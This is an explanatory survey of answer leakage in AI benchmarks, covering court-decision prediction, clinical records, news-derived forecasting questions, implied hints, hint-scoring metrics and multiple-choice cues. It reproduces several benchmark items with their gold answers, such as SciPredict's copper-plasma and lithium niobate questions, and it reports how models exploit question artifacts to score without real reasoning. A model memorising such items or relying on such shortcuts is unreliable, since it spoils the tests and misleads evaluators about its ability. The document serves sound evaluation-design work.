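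Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, argue that the legal data determine which task a system can perform. They distinguish three tasks: finding the outcome in a judgment that states it, sorting judgments by outcome with the verdict removed, and forecasting an outcome from documents that existed before the decision. High accuracy at sorting judgments doesn't mean that a system could forecast the outcome of a new case.

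Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, surveyed more than 150 papers in the field and found that only about 7% actually forecast court decisions. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) gives the survey's count as 12 papers out of 171. The other 93% do not necessarily all have leaking items, because sorting old judgments by outcome is a legitimate task and the judge's account of the facts is a fair input for it. That account becomes a leak when a paper presents the resulting accuracy as the ability to predict a case.

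*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) tests a system that forecasts outcomes using only filings that the parties or the court made before the outcome. In ordinary civil cases in American state and federal courts, the system correctly predicted a win, loss or settlement for about 60% of documents, compared with 45% for always naming the most common outcome. Its most confident forecasts of a win or a loss were right 95% to 97% of the time, but only about 5% of documents allowed a forecast that confident.

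The difference between this result and a higher score from an older study can't be attributed to leakage alone, and the paper warns against direct comparison. Most earlier work predicted one of two outcomes, often for a single high court or area of law, and often used information that became available only with the decision. Isolating the effect of leakage would require running the same system on the same cases twice, once with the earlier filings and once with the judge's account.

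### Hospital records

Doctors write the discharge summary, the fullest account of a hospital stay, when the patient leaves. To test whether a model can make the diagnosis from what the doctors knew when the patient arrived, a developer has to remove the diagnosis and everything the doctors did because of it. The following record is a constructed example for a patient with an underactive thyroid.

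| Sentence in the discharge summary | Treatment in the test item |
|---|---|
| "Three months of tiredness, weight gain and feeling cold." | Keep, because the patient reported this on arrival |
| "Discharge diagnosis: hypothyroidism." | Cut, because it states the answer |
| "Started on levothyroxine." | Cut, because doctors mainly prescribe this hormone to people whose thyroid makes too little of it |
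| "Follow-up with the endocrinology clinic in six weeks." | Cut, because it narrows the diagnosis to hormonal disorders |
| "No family history of thyroid disease." | Uncertain |

The last sentence was true when the patient arrived, and it counts slightly against the correct diagnosis. But a doctor is more likely to record it after a blood test has pointed to the thyroid. Deleting the sections headed "Diagnosis" and "Treatment" wouldn't remove it, because it belongs to the patient's history. A note written on admission is a safer source than a history edited at discharge, even if both have the same heading.

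How much of the document to cut depends on the point in the case where the question is meant to begin. For example, a high level of thyroid-stimulating hormone nearly settles the diagnosis. That value has to stay in a question about interpreting laboratory results, but it reveals the answer if the question is which disease to suspect when the patient first arrives. In the second case, the fact that someone ordered the blood test also reveals the answer.

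Medicines need the same care, as in the high-blood-pressure study that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. A patient's list of medicines on admission is legitimate evidence for diagnosing a new illness, but it nearly reveals the answer when the test is whether a model can detect the patient's long-standing conditions.

### Questions written from the news

Forecasting benchmarks can protect against leakage by asking about events that haven't happened yet, but researchers must then wait for the answers. They therefore often use *backtesting*, asking a model about events that happened after its training but before the test. The person choosing the questions then already knows the answers, and the choice of questions alone can reveal them.

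Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call one form of this *logical leakage*. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher puts the question to a model in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a yes by 2025. A model that works out the test date, and that the researcher must already have an answer, can deduce that the answer is no. The same question was a good one in 2021. It leaks in 2025 because the researcher kept only questions that had an answer by then.

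Paleka and colleagues found such items in published datasets. A dataset by Halawi and colleagues included only questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. At least 3.8% of these questions had resolved early, so answering them required no forecasting. For example, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" could have resolved by January 2024 only if the answer was yes. In a dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for the same reason. Keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date solves this problem, but leaves fewer questions.

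Questions that a language model generates from news articles leak in another way, because newspapers report what happened and rarely mention unremarkable things that didn't. One yes-or-no question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. A forecaster who took the question at face value would put the chance near zero. But nobody would have thought to ask it beforehand, so a forecaster who knows it came from a news article would say yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way, though they acknowledge that the judgment is subjective.

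Gaps in news coverage can also reveal information about the answer. If a company closes early in 2025, reporters stop writing about it, so a generator working from later articles is unlikely to produce a question about its third-quarter revenue that year. In 2024, that question would have been reasonable, and the answer would have been zero. A forecaster who knows how the generator works can infer from a question about a company's later results that the company probably survived.

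To measure how far such shortcuts go, the researchers trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions from each source and tested it on later ones. It received no news articles and was too old to have been trained on text about any of the events. On four-choice questions from the dataset by Dai and colleagues, it scored up to 80%, where guessing would score 25%. (The paper's main text gives this figure for yes-or-no questions, but the appendix describing the experiment gives it for four-choice ones.) On questions that the researchers generated themselves, with a newer model and better prompts, DeBERTa still scored 55%. On yes-or-no questions that people had written for the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus, it scored 59% and 55%, against 50% for guessing. Some of its success could come from legitimate knowledge of what usually happens, but such a small, old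 model is unlikely to have reached 80% that way.

Developers can counter the bias towards events that happened by adding a similar question with the opposite answer. Wu, Lu and colleagues do this in CUSP, a set of 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific advances (*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, 2026). One question, whose answer is yes, asks whether researchers will show by December 2025 that a certain type of drug strengthens the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without adding to their effects on the heart and breathing. A matching question, whose answer is no, describes the same type of drug without the stronger pain relief. GPT-5.4 got both wrong. It answered no to the first because so narrow a claim seemed unlikely to come true by that date. An honest forecaster who didn't know where the question came from would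 reason the same way.

None of the six models scored above 52.6% on the yes-or-no questions overall, so the models do not seem to have found a usable shortcut. The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret. These questions ask which approach will make an advance possible, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Wu and colleagues conclude that models are good at recognising plausible mechanisms, but clues in the options could also have raised the score.

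Each advance in CUSP can be the basis for several kinds of question, and one question can reveal the answer to another. The yes-or-no question about the painkillers names the mechanism that is the correct answer to the multiple-choice question, and a third question, which asks when the advance will appear, assumes that it will. A developer has to give such questions to the model separately.

A second language model, the *critic*, checked the CUSP questions for faults, including obvious hints from after the event. In a human check on 200 of the advances, its precision ranged from 85.8% for multiple-choice questions to 96.8% for questions about dates. Precision here appears to mean the share of questions kept by the critic that people also found acceptable. The figures therefore combine leakage with every other fault the critic looked for, and don't measure its precision at detecting leaks.

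Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) report a figure for leakage alone in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. They built OpenForesight, a set of about 52,000 forecasting questions for training models, from news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. DeepSeek-V3 generated up to three questions from each article, each with a short background and rules for deciding the answer. The answers had to be open-ended, mostly names of people or places, which avoids the bias towards yes in yes-or-no questions. Llama-4-Maverick then removed invalid questions and selected the best one from each article.

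The researchers instructed DeepSeek-V3 not to reveal the answer, yet more than 40% of the chosen questions contained it word for word. Llama-4-Maverick checked each question's title, background and rules for the answer and replaced revealing details with general terms. This rewriting, along with some rejections, removed about 90% of the leaks. The researchers then discarded every question in which an exact text search still found the answer. Leak removal reduced the set from 157,260 questions to 150,500. Since more than 60,000 must have contained the answer at the start, the researchers repaired most of these rather than deleting them.

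The search could still have missed backgrounds that described the answer without naming it. In one item, the question is who will become Ukraine's new prime minister by July 17, 2025, and the gold answer is Yulia Svyrydenko. The published background says only that parliament will vote on an appointment. If a rewritten background had said that parliament would vote on "the economy minister", it would have identified her and still passed the search. Chandak and colleagues don't report how many such leaks remain.

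To test how leaks affect training, they trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on 30,000 unfiltered questions and another, in the same way, on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed. The first copy became worse at forecasting and the second became better. The likely reason, which they offer tentatively, is that the first copy learned to look for the answer in the question, which doesn't help when the answer isn't there. A third copy, trained on only 10,000 questions that had passed every filter, did better still, but that gain also reflects the removal of other faults.

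For the final test, the team wrote new questions from five other news outlets, and final manual checks left 302 of the original 1,000. They also stopped the model from retrieving any article from the month before the answer came out. Neither step removes the assumptions built into a question. A question asking for the name of Ukraine's new prime minister reveals that the old one will be replaced. This gives nothing away once parliament has scheduled the vote, but a forecaster working from older articles would not have known that there was a vacancy to fill.

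## Hints that imply the answer without stating it

Implied leakage usually works by elimination. For example, a question about who will become Ukraine's new prime minister rules out the current one, and other facts in the context may rule out more candidates. A test-taker who can rule out every answer but one has found the correct answer, perhaps without knowing why it is correct. Each fact may be harmless on its own, so a reviewer who checks the context one sentence at a time can miss the leak.

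### Eight candidates and three hints

In this constructed example, researchers grow tomato seedlings with eight different fertilisers, and the question asks which one produced the tallest plants. The question is meant to test reasoning about plant nutrition, so the context lists each fertiliser's ingredients. It also lists which are liquids and which are powders, which need refrigeration, and which contain a blue dye. Each feature applies to four of the eight, and no two fertilisers have the same combination.

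The context ends with three remarks about a follow-up trial, in which the researchers used more of the winning fertiliser.

| Remarks in the context | Candidates left | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12.5% |
| "We poured it straight from the bottle." | 4 | 25% |
| The first remark and "It went back in the fridge after each use." | 2 | 50% |
| Both of these and "It turned our gloves blue." | 1 | 100% |

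The percentages assume that the test-taker knows nothing about fertilisers and picks at random from the remaining candidates. None of the remarks names a fertiliser or mentions growth, so a text matcher would find nothing. Each remark alone leaves four candidates. If a reviewer deletes one remark and keeps the other two, the chance of a correct guess is still 50%, four times the chance with no remarks.

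The number of remarks is a poor guide to how much they reveal. If all three had shown only that the fertiliser was a liquid, four candidates would remain, because the second and third remarks would not rule out any more. Test-takers who know something about the subject also need fewer remarks. For example, a gardener who has already narrowed the choice to one liquid and one powder can identify the answer from the first remark alone.

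When an answer has several parts, revealing some of them can hint at the rest. In *Reasoning that Travels*, a 2026 paper on whether one model's reasoning helps another, a model reads part of a second model's reasoning and must answer immediately. On competition mathematics problems, 94.5% of first correct responses came at or after the point where the final answer appeared. On logic puzzles with many blanks, models first became correct when, on average, the answers to 82.8% of the blanks had appeared. A check for the complete answer would not have flagged many of those excerpts.

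### How a writer implies an answer by accident

Telling a language model not to reveal an answer may only stop it from stating the answer. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word and asked each to write a story without mentioning the word or hinting at it. None of the stories contained the secret word, but one model that had to hide "violin" described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant". Each model then read pairs of stories and had to pick the one written with a particular secret. Five of the seven models were right between 64% and 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

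A stricter instruction, to avoid everything associated with the secret word, made most models overcorrect. With Claude Opus 4.6, the reader's accuracy fell from 78% to 25% because the story was now noticeably unlike the secret word. Reversing each of the reader's choices would have given 75% accuracy.

This matters for benchmarks because developers often show a model the gold answer and ask it to write the context. But Holtzman and West tested creative writing, and they found a weaker effect in more rigid forms. When five of the models wrote five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4's essays clearly revealed its secret. A description of an experiment leaves the writer less freedom than a story does, but the writer still chooses which details to include.

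Developers can also select for implied answers without meaning to. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write short hints that would help models answer questions about photographs. They gave GPT-5 the correct answer and had it propose a hint, then had a second run edit the hint so that it would not directly reveal the answer. For questions that a model had got wrong, they kept only hints that led it to the right answer. A hint can pass that test by telling the model where to look or by implying the answer.

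Each hint also had to give the model a choice between two plausible alternatives. If a question has four options and the hint mentions two of them, including the correct one, a random guess between those two is right half the time instead of a quarter. The finished hint generator never sees the answer, which limits leakage here, but a benchmark context written and selected this way would lack that protection.

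### Two ways to score a hint

Researchers who study hint generation have developed numerical scores for answer leakage. They aim to help people answer quiz questions for themselves, so a good hint has to narrow the possibilities without stating the answer. Much of the work comes from Jamshid Mozafari, Adam Jatowt and others at the University of Innsbruck, who also worked on the inferential dataset with the Lionel Messi example.

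For *TriviaHG*, Mozafari, Jangra and Jatowt (2024) had Microsoft's Copilot write ten hints for each of thousands of trivia questions and told it to leave out the answer. They then reduced the words to their dictionary forms and deleted every hint that shared a word with the answer. This filter could miss their own example of leakage, in which the question is who won the men's volleyball world championship in 2018 and the hint is "Their official language is Polish." If the gold answer is "Poland", the filter would keep the hint because "Polish" and "Poland" have different dictionary forms.

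People find the task hard too. For *WikiHint* (Mozafari, Gerhold and Jatowt, 2025), crowdworkers received a question, its answer and a Wikipedia article, and wrote five hints. Three judges reviewed each submission and rejected 1,788 of the 2,788 (64%), most often because a hint directly revealed the answer or was a single word instead of a sentence. The paper gives no separate count for each reason. Since each submission contained five hints, the share of individual hints that leaked was probably well below 64%.

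WikiHint introduced an automatic leakage score based on the meaning of words:

1. RoBERTa, a small language model, represents each word of the hint, and the answer, as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.
2. A program compares each word with the answer and gives the pair a similarity score, with higher scores for closer meanings.
3. The program reports the highest of these scores and their average.

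An average of the word scores can obscure a stated answer. If nine words in a ten-word hint score 0.2 and the tenth is the answer itself, with a score of 1, the average is only 0.28. The maximum score would reveal that word, but neither measure can detect an answer that is implied only by several words together.

The second score, *convergence*, comes from TriviaHG and measures elimination:

1. A language model lists up to 20 plausible answers to the question.
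2. For each one, the model says whether the hint fits it.
3. If the hint doesn't fit the correct answer, it scores 0. Otherwise its score is 1 − (v − 1)/n, where n is the number of candidates and v is the number that the hint fits, including the correct one.

A score of 1 means that only the correct answer fits. The score is close, but not identical, to the share of wrong candidates that the hint rules out. In the fertiliser example, each remark fits four of the eight candidates, so it scores 0.625 (1 − 3/8) but rules out 57% of the wrong answers (four of seven). A hint that rules out nothing would score 1/8 instead of 0.

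*HINTEVAL* (Mozafari, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) includes both scores in a software toolkit for testing hints. The example question is which musician's album "Bad" produced five consecutive number-one singles, and the answer is Michael Jackson.

| Hint | Word similarity to the answer | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| His nickname is the "King of Pop" | 0.37 | 1 |
| His famous move is the "moon walk" | 0.39 | 1 |
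| "Beat It" is on his album "Thriller" | 0.42 | 1 |
| He has 39 Guinness World Records | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| He married Lisa Marie Presley and then Debbie Rowe | 0.37 | 1 |

Anyone who has heard the nickname knows the answer, yet that hint ties for the lowest similarity score. The hint about world records has the highest similarity score, although it is the only one that leaves other musicians as possible answers. A filter based on word similarity would therefore remove the least revealing hint first. This example is not typical, since the two scores tended to rise together across TriviaHG and WikiHint, but it shows that the similarity score can be a very poor measure of how much a particular hint reveals.

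Hints that pass a similarity filter can still help people a great deal. In a trial with the toolkit, Mozafari and colleagues generated 2,500 hints for 500 questions and removed the 286 that scored above 0.8 for leakage. Thirty participants split the questions and answered 89 of the 500 (17.8%) correctly without hints. The total rose to 401 (80.2%) after they read the remaining hints. Some of the gain may have come from extra attempts, because participants could keep trying as they read each hint and no comparison group had extra attempts without hints. But extra attempts alone seem unlikely to have more than quadrupled the score.

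### What convergence misses

Convergence depends on the scoring model's factual knowledge. The hint about Jackson's marriages rules out every other musician only for someone who knows whom he married. When Mozafari and colleagues scored the same GPT-4 hints with two versions of Llama 3.1, the average convergence was 0.48 with the larger version and 0.14 with the smaller. A developer who used the smaller model could therefore conclude that the hints reveal very little.

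The score is also a poor predictor of which of two hints people will find more useful. On average, the hints that WikiHint's crowdworkers ranked as more helpful had higher convergence. But when the researchers used convergence to pick the better hint from a pair, their picks matched the workers' only 40.8% of the time, which is worse than chance. Ties may explain part of this, since many hints can share a score of 1.

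These scores apply to one hint at a time, which is the larger difficulty for benchmark developers. In *Context Convergence Improves Answering Inferential Questions*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) studied groups of hints by averaging their scores. For each of 2,000 TriviaHG questions, they formed every possible group of three, four or five hints and compared the ten groups with the highest average convergence with the ten lowest. Six small language models answered correctly 5.7 to 8.8 percentage points more often with the high-scoring groups. Choosing hints by their similarity to the question worked less reliably, and more similar hints gave worse results for the two smallest models.

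However, an average doesn't show how the hints combine. The three fertiliser remarks each score 0.625 and so average 0.625, but together they leave one candidate. Three remarks that all reveal only that the fertiliser is a liquid have the same average but leave four candidates. A developer can tell these cases apart by listing the plausible answers and checking them against the whole context at once. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025), a study of hints for learners, likewise has a language model judge a set of hints together.

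This check still can't establish that a context leaks. If a question has one correct answer and the context contains enough evidence to work it out, a perfect reasoner will always narrow the candidates to one. High convergence therefore indicates leakage in some tests and a well-made item in others.

### A dataset that requires elimination

The inferential dataset that Mozafari and colleagues published in 2026, called QUIT, uses high-convergence hints deliberately. It draws on the questions and hints in TriviaHG and WikiHint. For each question that passed their filter for leaking hints, the researchers kept the five hints with the highest convergence. They joined these into passages using every possible selection and order, which gives 325 passages per question:

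5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120 = 325

The terms are the numbers of passages with one, two, three, four and five hints. The final dataset has 7,401 questions and about 2.4 million passages. The reported rate at which passages contain the answer is 0.00.

Leakage checks depend on having a complete list of correct answers, and the team found some of these late, when human reviewers accepted model answers that the automatic marking had rejected. A hint might contain one of these newly accepted answers, so the team reran the leakage filter and removed any question that now failed.

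The passages can reveal a lot about the answer without stating it. Gemma 3 4B, a small model that could answer none of the test questions unaided, answered 90.16% of them correctly from at least one passage. This is a best case, because each question had many passages and the model needed to succeed with only one. The figure was 62.5% for Qwen 3 8B and 40.68% for Llama 3.2 1B, so the same hints help some models much more than others.

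Search programs often missed these passages. The best of five returned a passage that sufficed to answer the question in its top 100 results for 30% of questions, compared with 94% on Wikipedia, where passages often state the answer. A leak detector that looks for passages resembling the question would probably have the same weakness.

### Where evidence ends and leakage begins

All useful evidence rules something out, so leakage can't be defined as narrowing the possibilities. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that the background knowledge in SciPredict may help models partly because it "narrows the space of plausible outcomes", and they treat this as a legitimate benefit. A developer therefore needs another criterion for deciding which facts to keep. Three are available, and they sometimes give different results.

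A developer can ask whether the test-taker still needs the intended reasoning to answer the question. This criterion follows directly from the definition of answer leakage, so it should take precedence when the criteria conflict. It is also the hardest to apply, because a reviewer has to imagine how different people might solve the item.

*EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of AI tutors, turns this criterion into a rule. A tutor leaks the answer by stating part of it, or a key intermediate result that the student was supposed to derive. For 2 × 12, saying "20 + 4" counts as a leak, but a hint about the general direction does not. Allowing directional hints works for arithmetic, where knowing that the answer is above 20 leaves many possibilities. It would fail for the seedling item, whose options are taller, about the same and shorter, because the direction is the answer.

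Another criterion is whether someone with no training in the subject could answer, which developers can test by recruiting such people. This would catch the sentence about the lamps in the seedling item, but it can also miss real hints and flag fair questions. "Started on levothyroxine" gives the diagnosis to a doctor but means nothing to most other people. And a layperson may answer correctly by applying a principle explained in the context, as the question's writer intended.

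The easiest criterion to check is whether the fact would be available in real use. By this criterion, the context could include earlier studies but not the final height of the lamps. However, an available fact can still give away what the test-taker is supposed to work out, as when a bug report explains the fix.

The table applies the criteria to four earlier examples.

| Fact in the context | What the item tests | Intended reasoning still needed? | Could a non-expert answer? | Available in real use? |
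|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lamps over the fan-blown seedlings ended up lower | Predicting growth | No | Yes | No |
| The patient started on levothyroxine | Diagnosis on arrival | No | Probably not | No |
| The bug report explains the whole fix in words | Diagnosing and repairing a fault | Mostly not | Probably not | Yes |
| Repeated bending releases a hormone that slows growth | Reasoning from a mechanism to a result | Yes | Yes, by following the steps | Yes |

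A developer who used only the second criterion would keep the levothyroxine and the explained fix, and might remove the sentence about the hormone. A developer who used only the third would keep the fix. The second and third criteria are more useful as reasons to examine a fact more closely, and the first as the test for whether to keep it.

### The lithium niobate item

One of SciPredict's physics questions falls near the boundary. It concerns modulators, devices that use a voltage to control how much light passes through them. The researchers made one from lithium niobate and another from lithium tantalate, set both to the same operating point, and recorded how far each one's output drifted over 16 minutes. The question asks for the lithium niobate modulator's total drift in decibels. The gold answer is any value from 7.2 to 8.8 decibels, roughly a five- to eightfold change in the light's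 power.

According to the background, a known effect in such devices gets worse as the light gets stronger, makes them less stable, and has been a major problem for lithium niobate technology. The test-taker therefore learns that the device drifts and has reason to think the drift is large enough to matter, but can't tell how large it is.

The background looks more like evidence than leakage, though this is an interpretation of the published item, not a finding by Sehwag and colleagues. The question asks for the size of the drift, which the test-taker still has to estimate. A non-expert could say that the output will drift noticeably but would have little basis for choosing 8 decibels over 3 or 15. The background information would also have been available before the experiment. *High-power handling and bias stability of thin-film Lithium Tantalate microring resonators* (2026), a paper on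 similar devices, treats the instability of lithium niobate as an established problem and cites earlier work on it.

By a rough calculation, the background barely helps someone guess the number. Suppose a guesser considers any drift from 0 to 20 decibels equally likely. The accepted range is 1.6 decibels wide, so the chance of landing in it is 8%. If the guesser infers from the background that the drift is at least 3 decibels, the chance rises to 1.6/17, or about 9%.

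The same background would reveal much more if the question asked which of the two modulators drifted further. A random guess would be right half the time, but a reader who had just learned that instability is a major problem for lithium niobate would choose the lithium niobate modulator, even with no other knowledge of either material. The fact would still be available in real use, so it would pass the third criterion. Under the first, it would be a leak if the question was meant to test knowledge of the two materials, but fair evidence if it was meant to test whether someone can apply earlier findings to a new experiment.

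## Wording of questions and options that gives the answer away

A small change to a question can make fair evidence give away the answer, as with the two versions of the lithium niobate question. The wording can also reveal the answer by itself, even when the context doesn't or when there is no context. Such cues matter most in multiple-choice items, where the test-taker only has to recognise the right option.

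### Test-wiseness

Educational researchers described such cues long before anyone tested language models. In *An Analysis of Test-Wiseness* (1965), Millman, Bishop and Ebel defined *test-wiseness* as the capacity to use the features of a test or the test-taking situation to get a high score. They treated it as logically independent of subject knowledge, so two students who know equally little can get different scores.

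*Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) describes two 24-item tests of how well students use cues in the wording to find the correct answer. Each test has four items for each of six cues, such as a long correct option or a word that the question and the answer share. The 39 new medical students who took both tests averaged about 65%. Their scores on the two tests correlated at 0.68, which suggests that some people are consistently better than others at using cues, though the group was small.

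People who write tests often don't notice the cues they give. Carter (1986), in *Test-Wiseness for Teachers and Students*, collected seventh-graders' comments on a test made of deliberately faulty items. The students were good at working out answers from the cues, while teachers seemed unaware that they were giving any. Some institutions teach students to use cues. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences tells students who don't know an answer that the longest option is usually correct, though it warns that cues can fail.

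Test writers have rules for avoiding cues. Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002), in *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, checked 31 rules against 27 textbooks and 27 studies and reviews. One rule is to avoid giving clues to the right answer, and Haladyna and colleagues list six kinds:

- absolute words, such as "always" and "never";
- options that repeat or resemble words in the question;
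- grammatical mismatches;
- a correct option that stands out;
- pairs or triplets of options that point to the answer;
- absurd options.

### How each cue works

Grammar can rule out options that don't fit the question. One benchmark item in the appendix to Balepur and colleagues' paper on BenchMarker, their checking tool, begins "The moon orbits an object that orbits the" and offers "mars" as an option. "The mars" is ungrammatical, so a reader can discard that option without knowing any astronomy.

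*Repeated words* link the question to one option. Another item in the appendix asks what you do in the evening if you return to work in the morning, and the answer is "leave work". A test-taker can find the answer by looking for the word "work" among the options.

*Length and detail* give away the answer because writers add conditions to the correct option so that nobody can dispute it, as in "shorter, though the difference varied from plant to plant" in the seedling item. Wrong options don't need these conditions, so they are often shorter.

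*Absolute terms* have the opposite effect, because a single exception makes an absolute statement false. Baylor College of Medicine's *Technical Item Flaws* gives an example question about memory loss in advanced Alzheimer's disease. Two of the five options contain "never", and one of these is that the memory loss "is never severe". Discarding both raises the chance of a correct guess from 20% to 33%. Another option, that the loss "possibly involves" a certain system of nerve cells, is much harder to prove wrong.

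*Convergence* means that the correct option has more in common with the other options than they have with one another. Suppose the seedling item also asked about stem thickness:

> (a) shorter, with thicker stems
> (b) shorter, with thinner stems
> (c) taller, with thicker stems
> (d) no different

Option (a) has the same height as (b) and the same stems as (c), while no other option shares a feature with more than one of the rest. This pattern is common when a writer starts with the correct answer and changes one part at a time to produce wrong ones. A test-taker can work backward from the pattern and guess that (a) is correct.

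*Opposite options* suggest that one of the two is correct. UAMS gives the example of a question about the effect of adding items to a test, with increased reliability and decreased reliability among its four options. A test-taker who assumes that one of these is right has a 50% chance of guessing correctly instead of 25%. NCCPA's *Test-Wise Clues to Avoid* (2020), from the body that certifies physician assistants in the United States, recommends including two such pairs, or a pair that doesn't contain the correct answer.

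*Presupposition* occurs when a question assumes its own answer. "How much shorter were the fan-blown seedlings?" reveals the answer if the options are "4 cm taller", "no difference" and "6 cm shorter". A developer could easily create this leak by adding options to a question that originally asked for a number.

Another item in the same test can also supply the answer. If question 3 asks whether wind makes seedlings taller or shorter, and question 9 asks why wind keeps seedlings short, a person taking the whole test can go back and correct their answer to question 3. The University of Hamburg's *Avoidance of Cues* warns writers about such hints. A model that receives each item separately can't use them, so this cue can raise human experts' scores without changing the model's. The risk is greatest when several questions share a context, as in CUSP.

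### Checking a whole benchmark for a cue

A cue in one item may be a coincidence. If length is unrelated to correctness in a four-option test, the longest option will be correct about a quarter of the time. The test leaks answers through length only if the longest option is correct more often than that.

A program can count how often the longest option is correct. In a benchmark of 200 four-option items, the number expected by chance is 50, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6. If the longest option is correct in 80 items, the excess is about five standard deviations, which is far too large to be chance. Someone who knows nothing about the subject could then score 40% by always picking the longest option.

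The same count works for repeated words and for absolute terms, which a program can find using a list. Convergence is harder to count because someone must first decide which features of the options to compare.

### The copper-plasma item

A SciPredict item has at least one of these cues. It describes an experiment in which lasers send shock waves into a thin copper foil from both sides, turning it into a plasma several times denser than the solid metal. The options differ in whether the shock waves were flat, or *planar*, and in how the copper's absorption of X-rays changed. They mention two features of the absorption: the K-edge, an energy above which copper absorbs much more strongly, and a resonance, where electrons absorb X-rays of one particular energy.

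| Option | Shock waves | K-edge | Resonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not planar | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| B (gold answer) | Planar | Moves to higher energy | Moves to higher energy |
| C | Planar | Moves to lower energy | Moves to lower energy |
| D | Planar | Moves to higher energy | Doesn't move |

In the question's set-up, the researchers "verified" the planarity of the shock waves with two instruments, "ensuring symmetric compression". A reader who knows no plasma physics can therefore rule out option A, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/4 to 1/3. The other three options all describe the shock waves as highly planar, which also suggests that A is wrong.

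The correct option, B, also seems to have the most in common with the others. B, C and D share planar shock waves, B and D share the direction of the K-edge's movement, and B and C share a resonance that moves. If an option gets one point each time it shares a feature with another option, B scores 4, C and D score 3, and A scores 0. But B leads only if any movement of the resonance counts as a shared feature. If the direction must match too, B and D tie at 3.

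Convergence, or picking the option that shares the most with the others, is also not a reliable way to find SciPredict's answers. In the capuchin item, that option is that the white-faced monkeys have the highest social tolerance and the lowest problem-solving ability. It shares the first half with one option and the second half with another, but it is wrong, because the gold answer is that they are lowest on both.

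Sehwag and colleagues do not discuss these cues. Their reviewers checked that wrong options were plausible, but option A looks implausible only when compared with the set-up. The screen for set-ups that state the answer would also miss this cue, because the set-up only rules out one wrong option.

The copper item is also unclear. It introduces an investigation of when the shock waves emerge and how fast they travel, but none of the options is about either. Three of them are about the X-ray spectrum, which a different instrument recorded. This mismatch could make the item harder for someone who knows the physics, and the cue makes it easier to answer without that knowledge.

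If many items had a similar fault, scores could rise noticeably. About 162 of SciPredict's 405 items are multiple-choice. Suppose each had four options and the set-up ruled out one wrong option. Someone guessing among the other three would expect to get 54 right instead of 40.5, which would raise the overall score by 3.3 percentage points. That is about as much as models gained from the background knowledge. One item can't show how common the fault is, but a developer could find out by checking each option against the set-up.

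Losing an option may do little harm. Haladyna (2022), in *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning*, recommends using only three options because the fourth and fifth are often so implausible that no student would choose them. He also considers random guessing an overrated threat, since someone would have to be extremely lucky to score much above their ability. By this argument, the copper item still works as a three-option question.

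Good and bad luck in random guessing tends to even out over a long test, but a cue that recurs across items helps the same test-takers every time. If one option in every four-option item is obviously wrong, guessing among the other three gives an average score of about 33%. That looks better than chance to readers who compare it with the 25% expected from four options.

### Automatic checks with BenchMarker

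BenchMarker, by Balepur and colleagues, automatically checks items against 19 item-writing rules from a 2006 study of nursing exams. For each rule, a language model reads the definition, three examples that break the rule and three that follow it, then judges whether the item breaks the rule. If the model is unsure, it must pass the item.

To test these judgments, one researcher labelled items from existing benchmarks by hand, producing 3,419 labels. A second researcher labelled a sample of 50 for each rule and agreed with the first on at least 85% of each sample. The best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched 82% of the human labels and had an F1 score of 0.66. Since 26% of the labels marked a violation, these figures imply that precision and recall were both about two-thirds.

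The model did worse on 4,123 existing labels for university exam questions, where only 7% or 8% of the labels marked a violation. Its F1 score of 0.39 implies a precision of about 0.3 and a recall of about 0.6. It agreed with 86% of the labels, but a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with 93%. BenchMarker's accuracy should be somewhat higher because it uses whichever model did best on each rule.

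Some cues are especially hard to judge. Balepur and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Command R, the model they recommend to researchers who can't use commercial ones, scored 0.94 at detecting "none of the above", but only 0.16 for words repeated in the correct answer and 0.09 for convergence, so its labels for those last two cues are almost useless.

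### Separating cues from unclear writing

BenchMarker's overall count of writing errors includes more than leaks. Many of the rules are about clarity, and a question can be vague or contain unnecessary details without revealing the answer. Test developers often separate clarity problems from clues to the answer. For example, the US National Board of Medical Examiners checklist in *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties* has a separate section for faults that reward test-wiseness.

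Balepur and colleagues ran BenchMarker on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. Four consist of student exam questions, and the other eight come from crowdworkers, researchers or language models. The table gives the percentage of items that BenchMarker flagged under each of the seven rules most relevant to leakage. The second column depends on how the rule is worded.

| Fault | Does it always help a guesser? | Student exams | Other benchmarks |
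|---|---|---|---|
| Options logically reveal the answer | Yes | 6.6 | 42.1 |
| Correct option combines features of the others | Yes | 16.5 | 18.0 |
| Correct option repeats words from the question | Yes | 4.3 | 9.1 |
| Some wrong options are implausible | Yes, by elimination | 11.3 | 56.1 |
| Options differ in length or detail | Only if the correct one stands out | 14.7 | 30.8 |
| Options don't match grammatically | Only if the mismatch is in a wrong option | 5.3 | 44.4 |
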